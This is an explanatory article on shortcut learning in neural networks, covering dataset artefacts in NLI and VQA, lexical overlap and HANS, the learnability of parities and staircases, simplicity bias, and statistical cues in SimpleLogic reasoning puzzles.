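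Every row and every column contains each label once, so no code word on its own makes any label more likely. This is the XOR table extended from two values to three. The original hypotheses still contain words that correlate with the labels, so Feng and colleagues also describe a dataset containing only the nine combinations. Neither baseline can do better than chance on this dataset, while a model given both code words can get every example right.

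A dataset of 550,000 examples would contain more than enough data to detect this artefact by counting word pairs. If the nine combinations were equally common, each would occur about 61,000 times. The baselines miss the artefact only because nobody designed them to check for combinations across the two sentences.

Feng and colleagues then looked for patterns across the two sentences in the real SNLI. Their BERT classifier scored 88.3% with both sentences and 70.1% with the hypothesis alone. Adding just the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised the score to 74.6%, correcting about 15% of the hypothesis-only model's errors. For example, one premise describes a boy hanging on a pole and smiling at the camera, and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying." The model predicted entailment from the hypothesis alone, but correctly predicted contradiction when the word "camera" was added.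 The most similar training examples also paired premises about cameras with hypotheses about crying children.

They call this an artefact because the extra word looks useless to a person. That seems right for "camera", but less clear for another of their examples, where the added noun is "train" and the hypothesis says that a boy is playing with toys. The premise is about a toy train, so a careful reader would use the noun as evidence. The gain of 4.5 points therefore probably reflects both artefacts and some legitimate inference.

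Their warning matters most for people who use baselines to build datasets. SWAG is a multiple-choice dataset whose wrong answers were chosen to fool a group of classifiers that included partial-input models. BERT then solved it easily with the full input. It may have used artefacts that the weaker classifiers couldn't detect, or it may have been better at the task, and we can't tell which from the baselines.

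### Lexical overlap

Some combinations are impractical to search for but easy to test once someone has thought of them. The best-known example in NLI is the lexical-overlap heuristic, which predicts entailment whenever every word in the hypothesis also appears in the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, illustrate it with the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge." The heuristic correctly predicts that this follows from "The judge was paid by the actor", but wrongly predicts that it also follows from "The actor was paid by the judge". The two premises contain the same words, so counting words or word combinations cannot distinguish them unless the counts include word order.

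Word counts miss the heuristic because it isn't about any particular word. To express it through the presence of words, one would have to check, for every word in the vocabulary, that the word is not in the hypothesis while missing from the premise. With 28,000 words and two sentences, that is a combination of 56,000 features. Yet if each sentence is a list of lower-case words, a single line of Python computes it:

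`set(hypothesis) <= set(premise)`

Once this feature is on the list, the ordinary test detects it easily. McCoy and colleagues counted the training examples in MultiNLI in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. The label was entailment in 2,158 of them (89%) and something else in 261. With three equally common labels, that gives a z of about 58. Complete overlap occurs in only 0.6% of the training set, although a network may learn much the same shortcut from examples with partial overlap.

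The 261 exceptions are also weaker evidence against the heuristic than they look. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A network can handle those by learning a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise has a negation.

McCoy and colleagues built HANS to test whether networks had learned the heuristic. It contains 30,000 sentence pairs with complete overlap, half of which are entailments. It tests plain overlap and two special cases. In the first, the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, such as "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced." In the second, it is a complete grammatical unit, such as "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran." The team generated the pairs from 30 templates and chose the vocabulary so that every sentence would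 be plausible.

BERT, trained on MultiNLI, scored 84% on the MultiNLI test set. On HANS, it classified 95 to 99% of the entailed pairs correctly. On the pairs that were not entailed, it scored 16% for word overlap, 4% for runs of words and 16% for grammatical units, where guessing would give 50%. When the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise, BERT scored 0%. Three other networks, including one that ignored word order, scored at most 11% on each of the three kinds of non-entailment.

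Difficulty alone doesn't explain why these scores are so lopsided. Crowd workers found HANS harder than MultiNLI, averaging 76%, but they did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%. BERT was also capable of the task. After McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 sentence pairs in the style of HANS to its training data, it scored almost 100% on every part of the test.

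That repair was partly superficial. When McCoy and colleagues left certain templates out of the added data, BERT sometimes handled the missing kinds of sentence well and sometimes failed completely. When the only passive premises in the added data were ones that did not entail their hypotheses, it scored 0% on passive premises that did. They suggest that BERT had learned to label every passive premise as non-entailment, which would replace the old shortcut with a new one.

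The heuristic still appears in larger networks trained on MultiNLI. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two 2024 language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 1,000 MultiNLI examples with the labels reduced to entailment and non-entailment. Both scored 92 to 93% on MultiNLI, but only 39% and 45% on the HANS non-entailments. Naming the heuristic in the training instructions and telling the model not to use it changed the HANS scores to 42% and 43%.

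Language models without such training do better. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) found that GPT-4o scored 82% overall on HANS without being given any examples, compared with 52% for a BERT model they trained on MultiNLI. This fits the view that the shortcut comes largely from the dataset, but GPT-4o is also a much more capable model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

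McCoy and colleagues found the heuristic by thinking about which shortcuts a network might use. A program can now suggest some of these shortcuts. In *UNMASK*, a language model was given training examples without their labels and wrote candidate features as one-line Python tests. Lexical overlap was among the features that passed the statistical checks. The model's own training data may well have included the published work on overlap, so this is weak evidence that it could find a pattern nobody had described.

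### Images have no word list

An image isn't divided into features the way a sentence is divided into words. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, which form about 11 billion pairs. These numbers are also poor features to count, because moving the camera slightly changes almost all of them, whereas a word stays the same wherever it appears. Counting pixel values can reveal a mark that is always in the same place, but not an object whose position varies from image to image.

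Investigators can get around this by having another program supply the features. Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) did so in *Beyond Question-Based Biases* for VQA v2, a dataset of questions about photographs. They ran an object detector with 1,600 possible labels, such as "racket" or "giraffe", on each photograph. They then searched about 413,000 training examples for combinations of question words and detected objects that often went with one correct answer. The search is feasible because a combination can't occur more often than any of its parts, so if a pair is too rare to keep, the program can ignore every larger combination that contains it.

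The search kept combinations that occurred at least about eight times and had the same answer at least 30% of the time. This is a far looser standard than a significance test corrected for millions of candidates, so the results were checked on new examples from the same dataset. The search produced about 1.12 million overlapping rules, roughly 90% of which mixed words with objects. One rule answers "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the photograph contains a racket. It was right for 98% of the 667 training examples it applied to, and for 99% of the new ones. It fails when someone asks which sport the background field is for and the answer is soccer. A classifier made from the rules alone answered 42% of the new questions correctly.

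Networks trained on the dataset seem to use similar combinations. Dancette and colleagues selected 63,298 of the new questions on which every applicable rule gives the wrong answer. The UpDown network scored 63.5% on all the new questions and 33.9% on this group. Part of the drop may be because these questions are harder, since fewer of them have "yes" or "no" as the answer. But for some rules, UpDown gave the rule's answer every time the rule applied, including when that answer was wrong.

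Frequent combinations can be counted in images too, but only if the detector has a label for each part. The rules also ignore where the objects are and how they relate to each other. In the pictures of stars and moons, a detector would list "star" or "moon" but leave out the corner, which the network had used. The 1,600 labels also have no entry for a photograph's compression level, or for whatever outside the lungs helped predict pneumonia in the masked X-rays.

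## Which combinations a network learns by gradient descent

A combination that counting misses is a problem only if the network learns it. Gradient descent, like counting, works from averages over the training examples, so many of the same combinations are hard for it to learn. But it can also build on what the network has already learned, which makes some complex rules easy to learn even though nobody would think to count them.

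### Why parities are hard to learn

If we code a present feature as +1 and an absent one as −1, the parity of k features is their product, apart from a possible change of sign. When the label is the product of three out of 30 features, a learner that guesses sets of three has 4,060 to choose from. One set predicts every label correctly, and each of the others is right half the time, so the learner can't improve a guess bit by bit.

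Finding which features a parity depends on takes few examples but can take a lot of computation. A parity of five features out of 1,000 has about 8 trillion possible sets, but each random example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so about 50 examples are enough to single out the right set. If every label is correct, a computer can treat the examples as simultaneous equations and solve them quickly. If even a small share of the labels are wrong, this method fails, and researchers believe that any other method needs a number of steps that grows as n raised to a power proportional to k, where n is the total number of features and k is the number in the parity.

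The statistical-query lower bound is a proven limit on algorithms that learn only from averages. Such an algorithm chooses a quantity that depends on an example and its label, such as "the label times feature 7", and receives its average over all the data, with a small error added. Gradients are averages of this kind. Barak, Edelman and colleagues explain in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) that finding a parity of k features out of n takes on the order of n^k such averages, although about k log n examples contain enough information to identify it. This is because different parities are uncorrelated with each other, so an average that would confirm one set of features gives no information about the others. Averaging over more examples makes fainter signals detectable, but the learner then needs many examples instead of many averages.

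Barak and colleagues show that the faint signal lies in the gradient of a single neuron. The neuron adds up all its inputs with equal weights and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise (a ReLU). Apart from its sign, the gradient for a feature's weight is the average of the label times that feature, with a zero for every example where the neuron is off. Multiplying the label by a feature in the parity cancels that feature and leaves a product of k − 1 features, while multiplying by any other feature gives a product of k + 1. The neuron is on when most features are present, and this correlates slightly with products of a few features and even less with products of more. The features in the parity therefore have slightly larger gradients than the others.

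The signal shrinks as k grows. With 101 features, the gradient is about 0.04 for the features in a parity of two and about 0.0004 for the rest. For a parity of four, these gradients are about 0.0004 and 0.00001. The noise in an average over N examples is about 0.7/√N, so reducing it to the size of the signal takes about 300 examples for the parity of two and about 3 million for the parity of four.

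Networks can still learn small parities by gradient descent. Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of small network on parities of two to four features out of 10, 20 or 30, with new random examples at every step. For every combination of network, starting weights, loss function and batch size, at least one learning rate produced perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least five of 25 runs. Transformers, the type of network used in current language models, also succeeded, but only with batches of at least 16 examples.

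In most of these runs, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose suddenly. During the plateau, the weights on the relevant features grew steadily, although neither the loss nor the accuracy showed it. A flat training curve is therefore weak evidence that a network isn't learning a hidden rule. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but none of a million runs finished much sooner than usual, which suggests that the network wasn't searching at random. The time also depended far more on the starting weights than on which examples the network saw.

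The number of steps rose steeply with n and k, and for larger n it rose faster than the initial trend. Making the networks wider eventually stopped helping. For a balanced parity of five words from SNLI's 28,000-word vocabulary, n^k is about 10²², far beyond any training run.

### Staircases

A rule can involve as many features as a parity and still be easy to learn if it also has simpler parts. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two functions of the same four features:

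x₁x₂x₃x₄

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄

The first is a parity. The second is called a staircase because the loss falls in steps as the network learns one term after another.

The shorter staircase f = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ shows how this works. Only x₁ correlates with f on its own, so it has by far the largest gradient at the start, and some neurons soon develop a large weight on it. The gradient for x₂ is much smaller at first because its effects on f cancel over all the examples. When x₁ is +1, f equals 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃, which tends to rise with x₂, and when x₁ is −1, f equals −1 − x₂ − x₂x₃, which tends to fall with x₂. But a neuron with a large positive weight on x₁ is active mostly when x₁ is +1, so the two effects no longer cancel for that neuron, and x₂ now has a large gradient too.

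The network then learns x₃ in the same way. Once a neuron is active mostly when x₁ and x₂ are both +1, f is 2 + x₃ on those examples, and the gradient for x₃ is large. The network only has to find one new feature at a time. It can't start this way on the parity x₁x₂x₃, because no single feature correlates with the label.

Abbe and colleagues turn this into a measure called leap complexity. They write the function as a sum of products, add the products one at a time, and count the new features each one brings in. The leap is the largest of these counts, using the order that makes this largest count as small as possible. Every staircase has a leap of 1, and a parity of four has a leap of 4. The function x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ also has a leap of 4, because its terms bring in one, two and four new features.

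They conjecture that a function with leap L takes about d^(L−1) training steps to learn, where d is the number of input features, or about d steps if L is 1. With 100 features, that is roughly 100 steps for the four-feature staircase and a million for the parity x₁x₂x₃x₄, ignoring constant factors. Adding the intermediate term x₁x₂ to the parity reduces the leap from 4 to 2 and the estimate to 100 steps.

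They proved a version of this for two-layer networks trained with a modified procedure on a restricted class of functions. They also tested it on a function that depends on 14 of 100 features. Its four terms introduce one, four, four and five new features, and the network learned the terms in that order, with long plateaus in between. The conjecture allows for rare exceptions in which the coefficients cancel, and it assumes that the features are independent and that every training step uses new examples.

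Staircases, like unbalanced parities, can mislead an investigator who relies on counts. Suppose the label is positive whenever the three-term staircase f is positive. The label then equals x₁, except when x₂ is absent and x₃ is present, in which case it is reversed. An investigator who counts would find that x₁ predicts the label 75% of the time and that neither x₂ nor x₃ is linked to the label on its own. A network trained on the same data could learn the whole rule.

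### Footholds in real data

If leap complexity is a good guide, the shortcuts that networks learn and people struggle to name will mostly be rules with a low-order part that correlates with the label on its own. Such correlations are common in real data. For example, part of a parity can correlate with the label when the parity's features are not present in exactly half the examples, and gradient descent can use this correlation just as a decision tree can. Barak and colleagues cite several proofs that networks learn parities efficiently when the inputs are not uniformly distributed.

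Balancing a dataset word by word therefore hides the combination from word counts and also removes the correlations between single words and the label that would have helped a network learn it. That may be enough to protect the dataset when the shortcut is a parity of many features, but probably not when it is a parity of two, which even small networks learn without those correlations.

Pretraining can also make a combination easier to learn. Leap complexity depends on the starting features, and a pretrained network starts with features it learned from other data. If one of these already represents x₁x₂x₃, the parity of those three features is a single-feature rule for that network and has a leap of 1. Lexical overlap is a likely example, since a language model that has learned to compare words across a text may already compute something close to it.

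There is some evidence that the starting features matter. Hermann and colleagues describe earlier work in which Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on images with two equally predictive features. The networks usually came to represent one feature more strongly, typically the one that a linear classifier could already read more easily from the untrained network. But nobody has a full list of the starting features of a large pretrained network, so nobody can calculate the leap of a proposed shortcut in advance.

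### When a shortcut and the core feature compete

Most datasets let a network reduce its loss by learning any of several rules. Trained networks tend to learn the simpler rules first, and sometimes learn nothing else, which is called simplicity bias. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts an extreme case that Shah and colleagues demonstrated in 2020. Each input joined two pictures, a handwritten 0 and a car in one class and a handwritten 1 and a truck in the other. Either picture alone was enough to determine the class, but the networks used only the digit, and replacing the vehicle didn't change their answers. Neither larger networks nor several standard remedies helped. The 2026 work reports that networks do use the vehicle when one selects features by their rank in a spectral analysis of training, so they were able to learn it.

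A car and a digit differ in many ways, so it is hard to say what "simpler" means here. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, made the comparison exact by using parities for both rules. In one of their datasets, the core feature is the parity of ten input bits, and it always equals the label. The shortcut is the parity of four other bits, and it matches the label in a fraction λ of the examples. Any remaining bits are irrelevant. Counts of single bits, pairs or triples would reveal neither rule.

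Early in training, the gradient strongly favours the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues' formula for the first step multiplies the shortcut's signal by 2λ − 1, because examples that agree with the shortcut and examples that contradict it have opposite effects. The signal also shrinks rapidly with the number of features in a parity. With 101 features and λ = 0.9, the formula gives a gradient about 6,000 times as large for the features of the four-way parity as for those of the ten-way parity.

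The same factor appears in a different simplified model in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026). In that model, a network at first learns the shortcut faster than the core feature if β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature and α is how often the shortcut agrees with the label. At 90% agreement, the shortcut has to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature.

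Once a network has learned the shortcut, it learns the core feature more slowly. With the usual loss function, each example affects the weights in proportion to the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. A network that relies only on the shortcut, and has the right degree of confidence in it, gives the wrong label a probability of 1 − λ when the shortcut is right and λ when it is wrong. The average over all examples is

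λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ)

Before training, the network gives each label a probability of 0.5, so the average is 0.5. The shortcut therefore reduces the gradient for the core feature to 4λ(1 − λ) of what it would have been. That is 75% when λ is 0.75, 36% when it is 0.9 and 4% when it is 0.99.

Qiu and colleagues trained two-layer networks of 100 neurons with new examples at every step. Simpler shortcuts delayed learning of the core feature more, but even shortcuts almost as complex as the core feature delayed it substantially. Training time changed little as the correlation grew stronger, up to a point, and then rose sharply. Still, even at λ = 0.99 the networks eventually learned the core parity perfectly.

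The networks did not necessarily forget the shortcut. The two rules occupied separate groups of neurons, and most of the shortcut's neurons continued to encode it until the end of training. To test how much of the shortcut remained, the researchers froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer to predict the shortcut from balanced data. When λ was high, the retrained layer could still predict the shortcut even after the network had trained for a long time. When λ was around 0.6, the shortcut faded as the network learned the core feature. In theory, the best weight for the shortcut falls to zero only when the network is completely certain of the core feature, which never happens in a finite training run.

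In another experiment, the shortcut was a staircase function of seven features and the core feature was one of 14, and the network learned parts of both at the same time. This matters because several popular remedies stop training early and treat the network's errors as the exceptions to the shortcut, assuming that it has learned only the shortcut by then. The errors matched the exceptions well on the parity data, but on the staircase data, the examples that were both errors and exceptions were always fewer than half of those that were either.

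*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* gives a fuller proof for a simpler pair of rules, where the shortcut is a single feature and the core rule is an XOR. At first, the weights for both grow exponentially at similar rates, but the shortcut has a head start that increases with the number of features. Once the network is confident on the examples that fit the shortcut, the XOR weights almost stop growing. If examples that break the shortcut are rare enough, the shortcut still decides nearly every prediction after the network has trained for as long as it would have needed to learn the XOR alone. In simulations with a larger share of these exceptions, several of the ten neurons began to learn the XOR after about 500 steps, while others kept the shortcut.

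The paper also gives the rate at which the XOR grows in an idealised single neuron once the shortcut has settled. In the notation above, this rate is 2λ(1 − λ) log(λ/(1 − λ)), which is about 0.40 when 10% of the examples are exceptions, 0.09 when 1% are and 0.014 when 0.1% are. A network that is learning the core feature may therefore still fail because training ends too soon.

### Availability and predictivity

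A feature's availability can outweigh its predictivity, as it did in the pictures of circles and squares. Hermann and colleagues studied this more precisely with inputs of 100 numbers that encoded two hidden features. The core feature predicted the label 90% of the time and the shortcut predicted it less often, but they made the shortcut up to 64 times as large in the input. Because the two features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would have used the shortcut a little, so they measured shortcut bias as a model's reliance on the shortcut beyond that of the ideal classifier.

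Linear models were nearly unbiased. Adding one hidden layer with a nonlinear activation, either ReLU or tanh, produced a clear bias towards the more available feature, and deeper networks were more biased. When the shortcut was available enough, networks relied on it more than on the core feature, even though the core feature was more predictive.

The paper's theory fits this pattern. For a very wide two-layer network, they calculated how sensitive the learned function is to each feature's size. In a linear network, the two sensitivities are always equal. In a ReLU network, the difference between them has the same sign as

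a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²

where a is a feature's availability and μ is a number that increases with its predictivity. The network is therefore more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of the two. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 70% of the time has a μ of about 0.52, so the weaker feature wins if it is more than about 2.4 times as available. The proof relies on several approximations, and the difference appears only in the ninth derivative of the measure they use. It shows which feature has the advantage, but not that the advantage is large.

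Their experiments with photographs suggest that the bias is large enough to matter. They trained a standard image network on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much further than it would have for an ideal classifier. The effect shrank when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed the background's colour.

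Availability depends on how deeply a feature is hidden as well as on its size. Hermann and colleagues also hid features behind layers of random nonlinear transformations, and found more shortcut bias when the core feature was hidden more deeply than the shortcut. A combination of features is hidden in much the same way, since a network has to compute it before using it. One would therefore expect networks to rely on a nonlinear shortcut mainly when the core feature is even harder to extract or predicts the label less well.

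### Why a perfect core feature may not be enough

Availability explains why networks learn a shortcut first, but not why they keep using it when the core feature predicts every training label and could bring the loss down to zero on its own. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that even a linear model can keep using the shortcut in this case.

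In one experiment, each example consists of 300 numbers. The first is a shortcut that agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples, multiplied by 10 to make it more available. The second is the label itself, written as +1 or −1, and the other 298 are random noise. A model that put all its weight on the second number would never make a mistake. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Its test accuracy was still below 50% after 50,000 passes through the training data.

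When a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, many choices of weights will do so. Gradient descent with the usual loss function leads towards one of them, the max-margin solution. An example's margin is the model's score for the correct label, so a larger margin means a more confident correct answer. The max-margin solution gives every training example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible sum of squared weights.

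A weight of 1 on the core feature would give every example the required margin, with a squared weight of 1. Because the shortcut is ten times as large, a weight of 0.1 on it gives the same margin with a squared weight of only 0.01, but it gets the exceptions wrong. The model can correct those with the noise. Each exception has its own pattern of 298 random numbers, and many tiny weights can pick out those patterns while adding little to the sum of squared weights. The solution with the smallest sum may therefore combine the shortcut with memorised exceptions. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature if the shortcut is large enough, there is enough noise, and fewer than a tenth of the examples are exceptions. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than there are training examples.

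This seems to contradict the finding that linear models are nearly unbiased, but the inputs that Hermann and colleagues used contained only the two features, so there was no noise with which to memorise the exceptions. Memorisation also helps to explain why the networks that Qiu and colleagues trained always learned the core parity in the end. Each training step used new examples, so the networks couldn't memorise the exceptions. Ordinary training repeats the same examples many times, and once the network has memorised the exceptions, they no longer push it towards the core feature.

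If this account is right, discouraging large differences in margin should help, because examples that fit a shortcut get larger margins. Puli and colleagues prove that in their linear task, a model with exactly the same margin on every example can use only the core feature, if there are more examples than weights. They also tested four loss functions that penalise large margins. On Waterbirds, accuracy for the worst combination of label and background rose from 70.8% with standard training to between 75.9% and 80.5%. On CelebA, where gender is a shortcut for hair colour, accuracy for the worst combination of hair colour and gender rose from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8%. Each figure averages only two runs, but all four loss functions also beat standard training on a third dataset, of toxic online comments.

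### Training settings and the amount of data

A network can learn different shortcuts from the same dataset under different training settings. On CelebA, Puli and colleagues found that changing the learning rate and the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, could raise accuracy on the worst group by more than 20 percentage points without any change to the loss function. They think the better settings keep margins from growing too large.

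Batch size may also affect which feature a network learns. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) models each training example as a player in a game with two strategies. The example's gradient can strengthen either the part of the network that computes the core feature or the part that computes the shortcut. The payoff is the resulting fall in that example's own loss, and strategies with higher payoffs spread. Under the paper's assumptions, all the examples end up strengthening the shortcut if every step uses the whole dataset, but the core feature if each step uses a small random batch.

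One test of this used coloured pictures of handwritten digits. The network had to tell low digits from high ones, and the colour matched the label 90% of the time. The gradients of the examples still fell into groups by colour after training on the whole dataset at once, but they fell into groups by digit after training in batches of 128. Adding random noise to the pictures strengthened the shortcut, which is expected if networks use noise to memorise the exceptions to the colour pattern.

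The theory assumes that the network already has two separate parts, and the tests used small networks on one simple dataset. Training in small batches also doesn't always prevent shortcut learning. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* proves that a network trained in batches learns the shortcut over the intended feature when exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough.

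More data from the same sources can help or harm. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare training to writing the shortest possible description of the labels. The description has two parts, the rule itself and the corrections needed where the rule predicts badly. For N examples, the total length is

(bits to describe the rule) + N × (extra bits per example)

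A complex rule shortens the total description only if there are enough examples for the bits it saves on them to offset its extra length. If the core feature takes 10,000 more bits to describe than a shortcut but saves 0.1 bits per example, it gives the shorter total description once there are more than 100,000 examples. This agrees with the common view that more data helps networks move beyond simple shortcuts.

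The same reasoning also applies to shortcuts more complex than the core feature. Marty and colleagues built a dataset of handwritten digits from several sources, in which a digit's colour was related to its label in a way that varied with the source. Each picture also had a small watermark, drawn from a set of random patterns specific to its source. A network that had memorised these patterns could use them to identify the source, and therefore how colour related to the label. Their theory predicts that a network will use colour alone when it has little data, the shape of the digit when it has more, and the watermarks when it has more still. They report that their trained networks followed this sequence. A network that has reached the last stage does better on new pictures from the same sources, but can fail on pictures from a source with unfamiliar watermarks.

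## A test case: logic puzzles with countless statistical cues

In natural language inference, most known cues come from how people wrote the sentences. Logic puzzles also have cues that come from logic itself, so careful data collection doesn't prevent them. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) used such puzzles to test whether BERT could learn to reason. It scored almost perfectly on new puzzles from the program that generated its training data. On the hardest puzzles from a second program, it did little better than guessing, although the correct method was the same.

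### The puzzles

The puzzles, called SimpleLogic, give some facts about a person named Alice and some if-then rules, and ask whether a further statement follows. Here is a small example:

- Facts: Alice is calm. Alice is kind.
- Rules: If calm and kind, then happy. If happy, then proud. If tall, then shy.
- Query: Alice is proud?

The answer is true, because the first rule makes Alice happy and the second makes her proud. The proof takes two steps, so the puzzle has a depth of 2. If the query were "Alice is shy?", the answer would be false, because nothing establishes that she is tall. For false queries, depth measures how far one has to search before ruling out a proof.

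The full puzzles use 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150, whose meanings don't matter. There are up to four rules for every adjective, each rule has one to three conditions, and the depth is at most 6. In a talk about the experiment, *AI can learn from data. But can it learn to reason?*, Van den Broeck (2023) put the number of possible puzzles at about 10³⁶⁰.

A simple procedure called forward chaining solves all of the puzzles. It applies every rule whose conditions are already established, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears.

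### Weights that solve every puzzle

Zhang and colleagues proved that BERT is capable of this procedure by working out weights that carry it out. The first layer of the network converts the text into a standard form, in which every rule has three slots for conditions and one for the conclusion. Each slot holds a code for an adjective and a number for whether it is established. In every later layer, each condition copies this number from any conclusion with the same adjective. The copied number is between 0.8 and 1 if the adjective is established and between 0 and 0.2 if it isn't. If a, b and c are the numbers for a rule's three conditions, the layer then computes

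10 × [ ReLU(a + b + c − 2.3) − ReLU(a + b + c − 2.4) ]

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. If all three conditions are established, the sum is at least 2.4 and the result is 1. If one of them isn't, the sum is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. Each layer therefore performs one step of forward chaining. A network with n layers can handle n − 2 steps, which is ten for the 12-layer BERT in the experiment. The researchers built this network, and it solved every puzzle of depth 10 or less.

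The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them.

### Two ways of generating puzzles

More than 99.99% of all possible puzzles have 30 adjectives and 120 rules, so sampling uniformly from them would produce a poor dataset. Zhang and colleagues used two other methods, each of which can generate any possible puzzle.

Rule-priority sampling (RP) first picks the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules at random. It then fills in the facts and rules with random adjectives, picks a random query, and finds the answer by forward chaining.

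Label-priority sampling (LP) assigns the answers before generating the rules and facts. It arranges the adjectives in levels and marks each one true or false at random. Every adjective above the bottom level gets a rule whose conditions are adjectives from the level below with the same mark. LP then adds random rules, leaving out any that would prove an adjective marked false. The bottom-level adjectives marked true become the facts.

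The researchers generated 80,000 puzzles of each depth with each method and held some back for testing. They also made LP*, a slight variation on LP in which statements tend to have more alternative proofs. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent at each depth, with the training set before each arrow and the test set after it.

| Depth | RP → RP | RP → LP | LP → LP | LP → RP | Both → both | Both → LP* |
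|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 98.1 |
| 1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 66.9 | 99.9 | 97.2 |
| 2 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 53.0 | 99.8 | 92.5 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 99.9 | 54.2 | 99.4 | 80.3 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 90.4 | 99.7 | 59.5 | 98.8 | 65.8 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 99.7 | 65.6 | 98.1 | 55.6 |
| 6 | 95.5 | 57.3 | 99.0 | 69.2 | 95.6 | 55.2 |

A network that had learned forward chaining would score the same on every set. After training on RP, BERT got 95.5% of the deepest RP puzzles right but only 57.3% of the deepest LP ones. Training on both RP and LP fixed this, but accuracy on the deepest LP* puzzles was still only 55.2%.

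The two networks that were each trained on one set failed in different ways. The one trained on LP did worse on two-step RP puzzles (53.0%) than on six-step ones (69.2%), whereas a procedure limited only by the number of steps it can carry out wouldn't do worse on shorter puzzles. The one trained on RP was at least 99% accurate on LP puzzles of up to two steps and got steadily worse on longer ones. It may have learned something close to the right procedure for short proofs and relied on cues for longer ones, but the results in the table aren't enough to confirm this.

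Other logic tasks have produced similar failures. *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* (2022) tested whether networks could spot inconsistent statements. It describes a network that handled longer chains than it had seen in training but did poorly on randomly generated problems. In *There’s No Such Thing as Simple Reasoning for LLMs*, Ariyani, Bouraoui and colleagues found that fine-tuned language models were brittle even on problems of at most three steps.

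### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

The simplest cue in these puzzles is the number of rules. Adding a rule can make a false query true by completing a proof, but it can never make a true query false, because the old proof still works. Logicians call this property monotonicity. If a program picks rules at random for a given set of adjectives and facts, each extra rule can therefore raise the chance that the query is true but never lower it. Among the RP puzzles, 49.9% of those with 38 rules had true queries, compared with 92.7% of those with 80 rules.

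This argument doesn't cover LP directly, because LP fixes the answers before it picks the rules. But Zhang and colleagues found the same upward trend in LP and in uniformly drawn puzzles, and they argue that it will appear in any dataset not deliberately built to avoid it. The exact relation between the number of rules and the answer differs between sampling methods, so a network that has learned RP's relation will misjudge some LP puzzles.

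Fixing the instructions to crowd workers can remove a giveaway word like "sleeping", but the logic puzzles have no comparable mistake to fix. The number of rules also adds no information for a solver that can run forward chaining. It is useful to a network only because it is easier to compute than a proof.

### From one cue to many

The number of facts is a cue for the same reason, since a fact is in effect a rule without conditions. A less obvious cue is what Zhang and colleagues call the branching factor:

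(number of facts + total length of the rules) / (number of facts + number of rules)

The branching factor is the average number of adjectives per statement. In the example about Alice, the two facts have one adjective each and the three rules have three, two and two, so the branching factor is 9/5, or 1.8. Rules with more conditions are harder to satisfy, so a high branching factor should make a true answer less likely, and it does in RP.

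Cues are stronger in combination. Of the RP puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% have true queries. Requiring a branching factor between 2.65 and 2.75 raises the share to 97.5%, and also requiring exactly 58 rules raises it to 99.1%.

A high branching factor normally suggests a false answer, but among puzzles with 15 facts, this fairly high range goes with even more true answers than usual. This is probably because facts are short and pull the average down, so when their number is fixed, a high average is a sign of many rules. If so, the branching factor interacts with the number of facts, and someone who looked only at its marginal correlation would get its direction wrong for these puzzles.

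Zhang and colleagues conclude that there are countless such cues, some too complicated for a person to construct. Listing them all is therefore hopeless, and sparse data also make any one combination hard to detect.

### What it costs to remove a cue

To test whether BERT used the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues made a version of RP in which that number didn't predict the answer. They generated far more puzzles than they needed and selected from them, keeping the size of the dataset and the mix of rule counts the same. Simply discarding true puzzles wherever there were too many would have left only 339 of the 2,322 puzzles with 80 rules, compared with 6,822 of those with 38 rules, so the network would have seen few puzzles with many rules.

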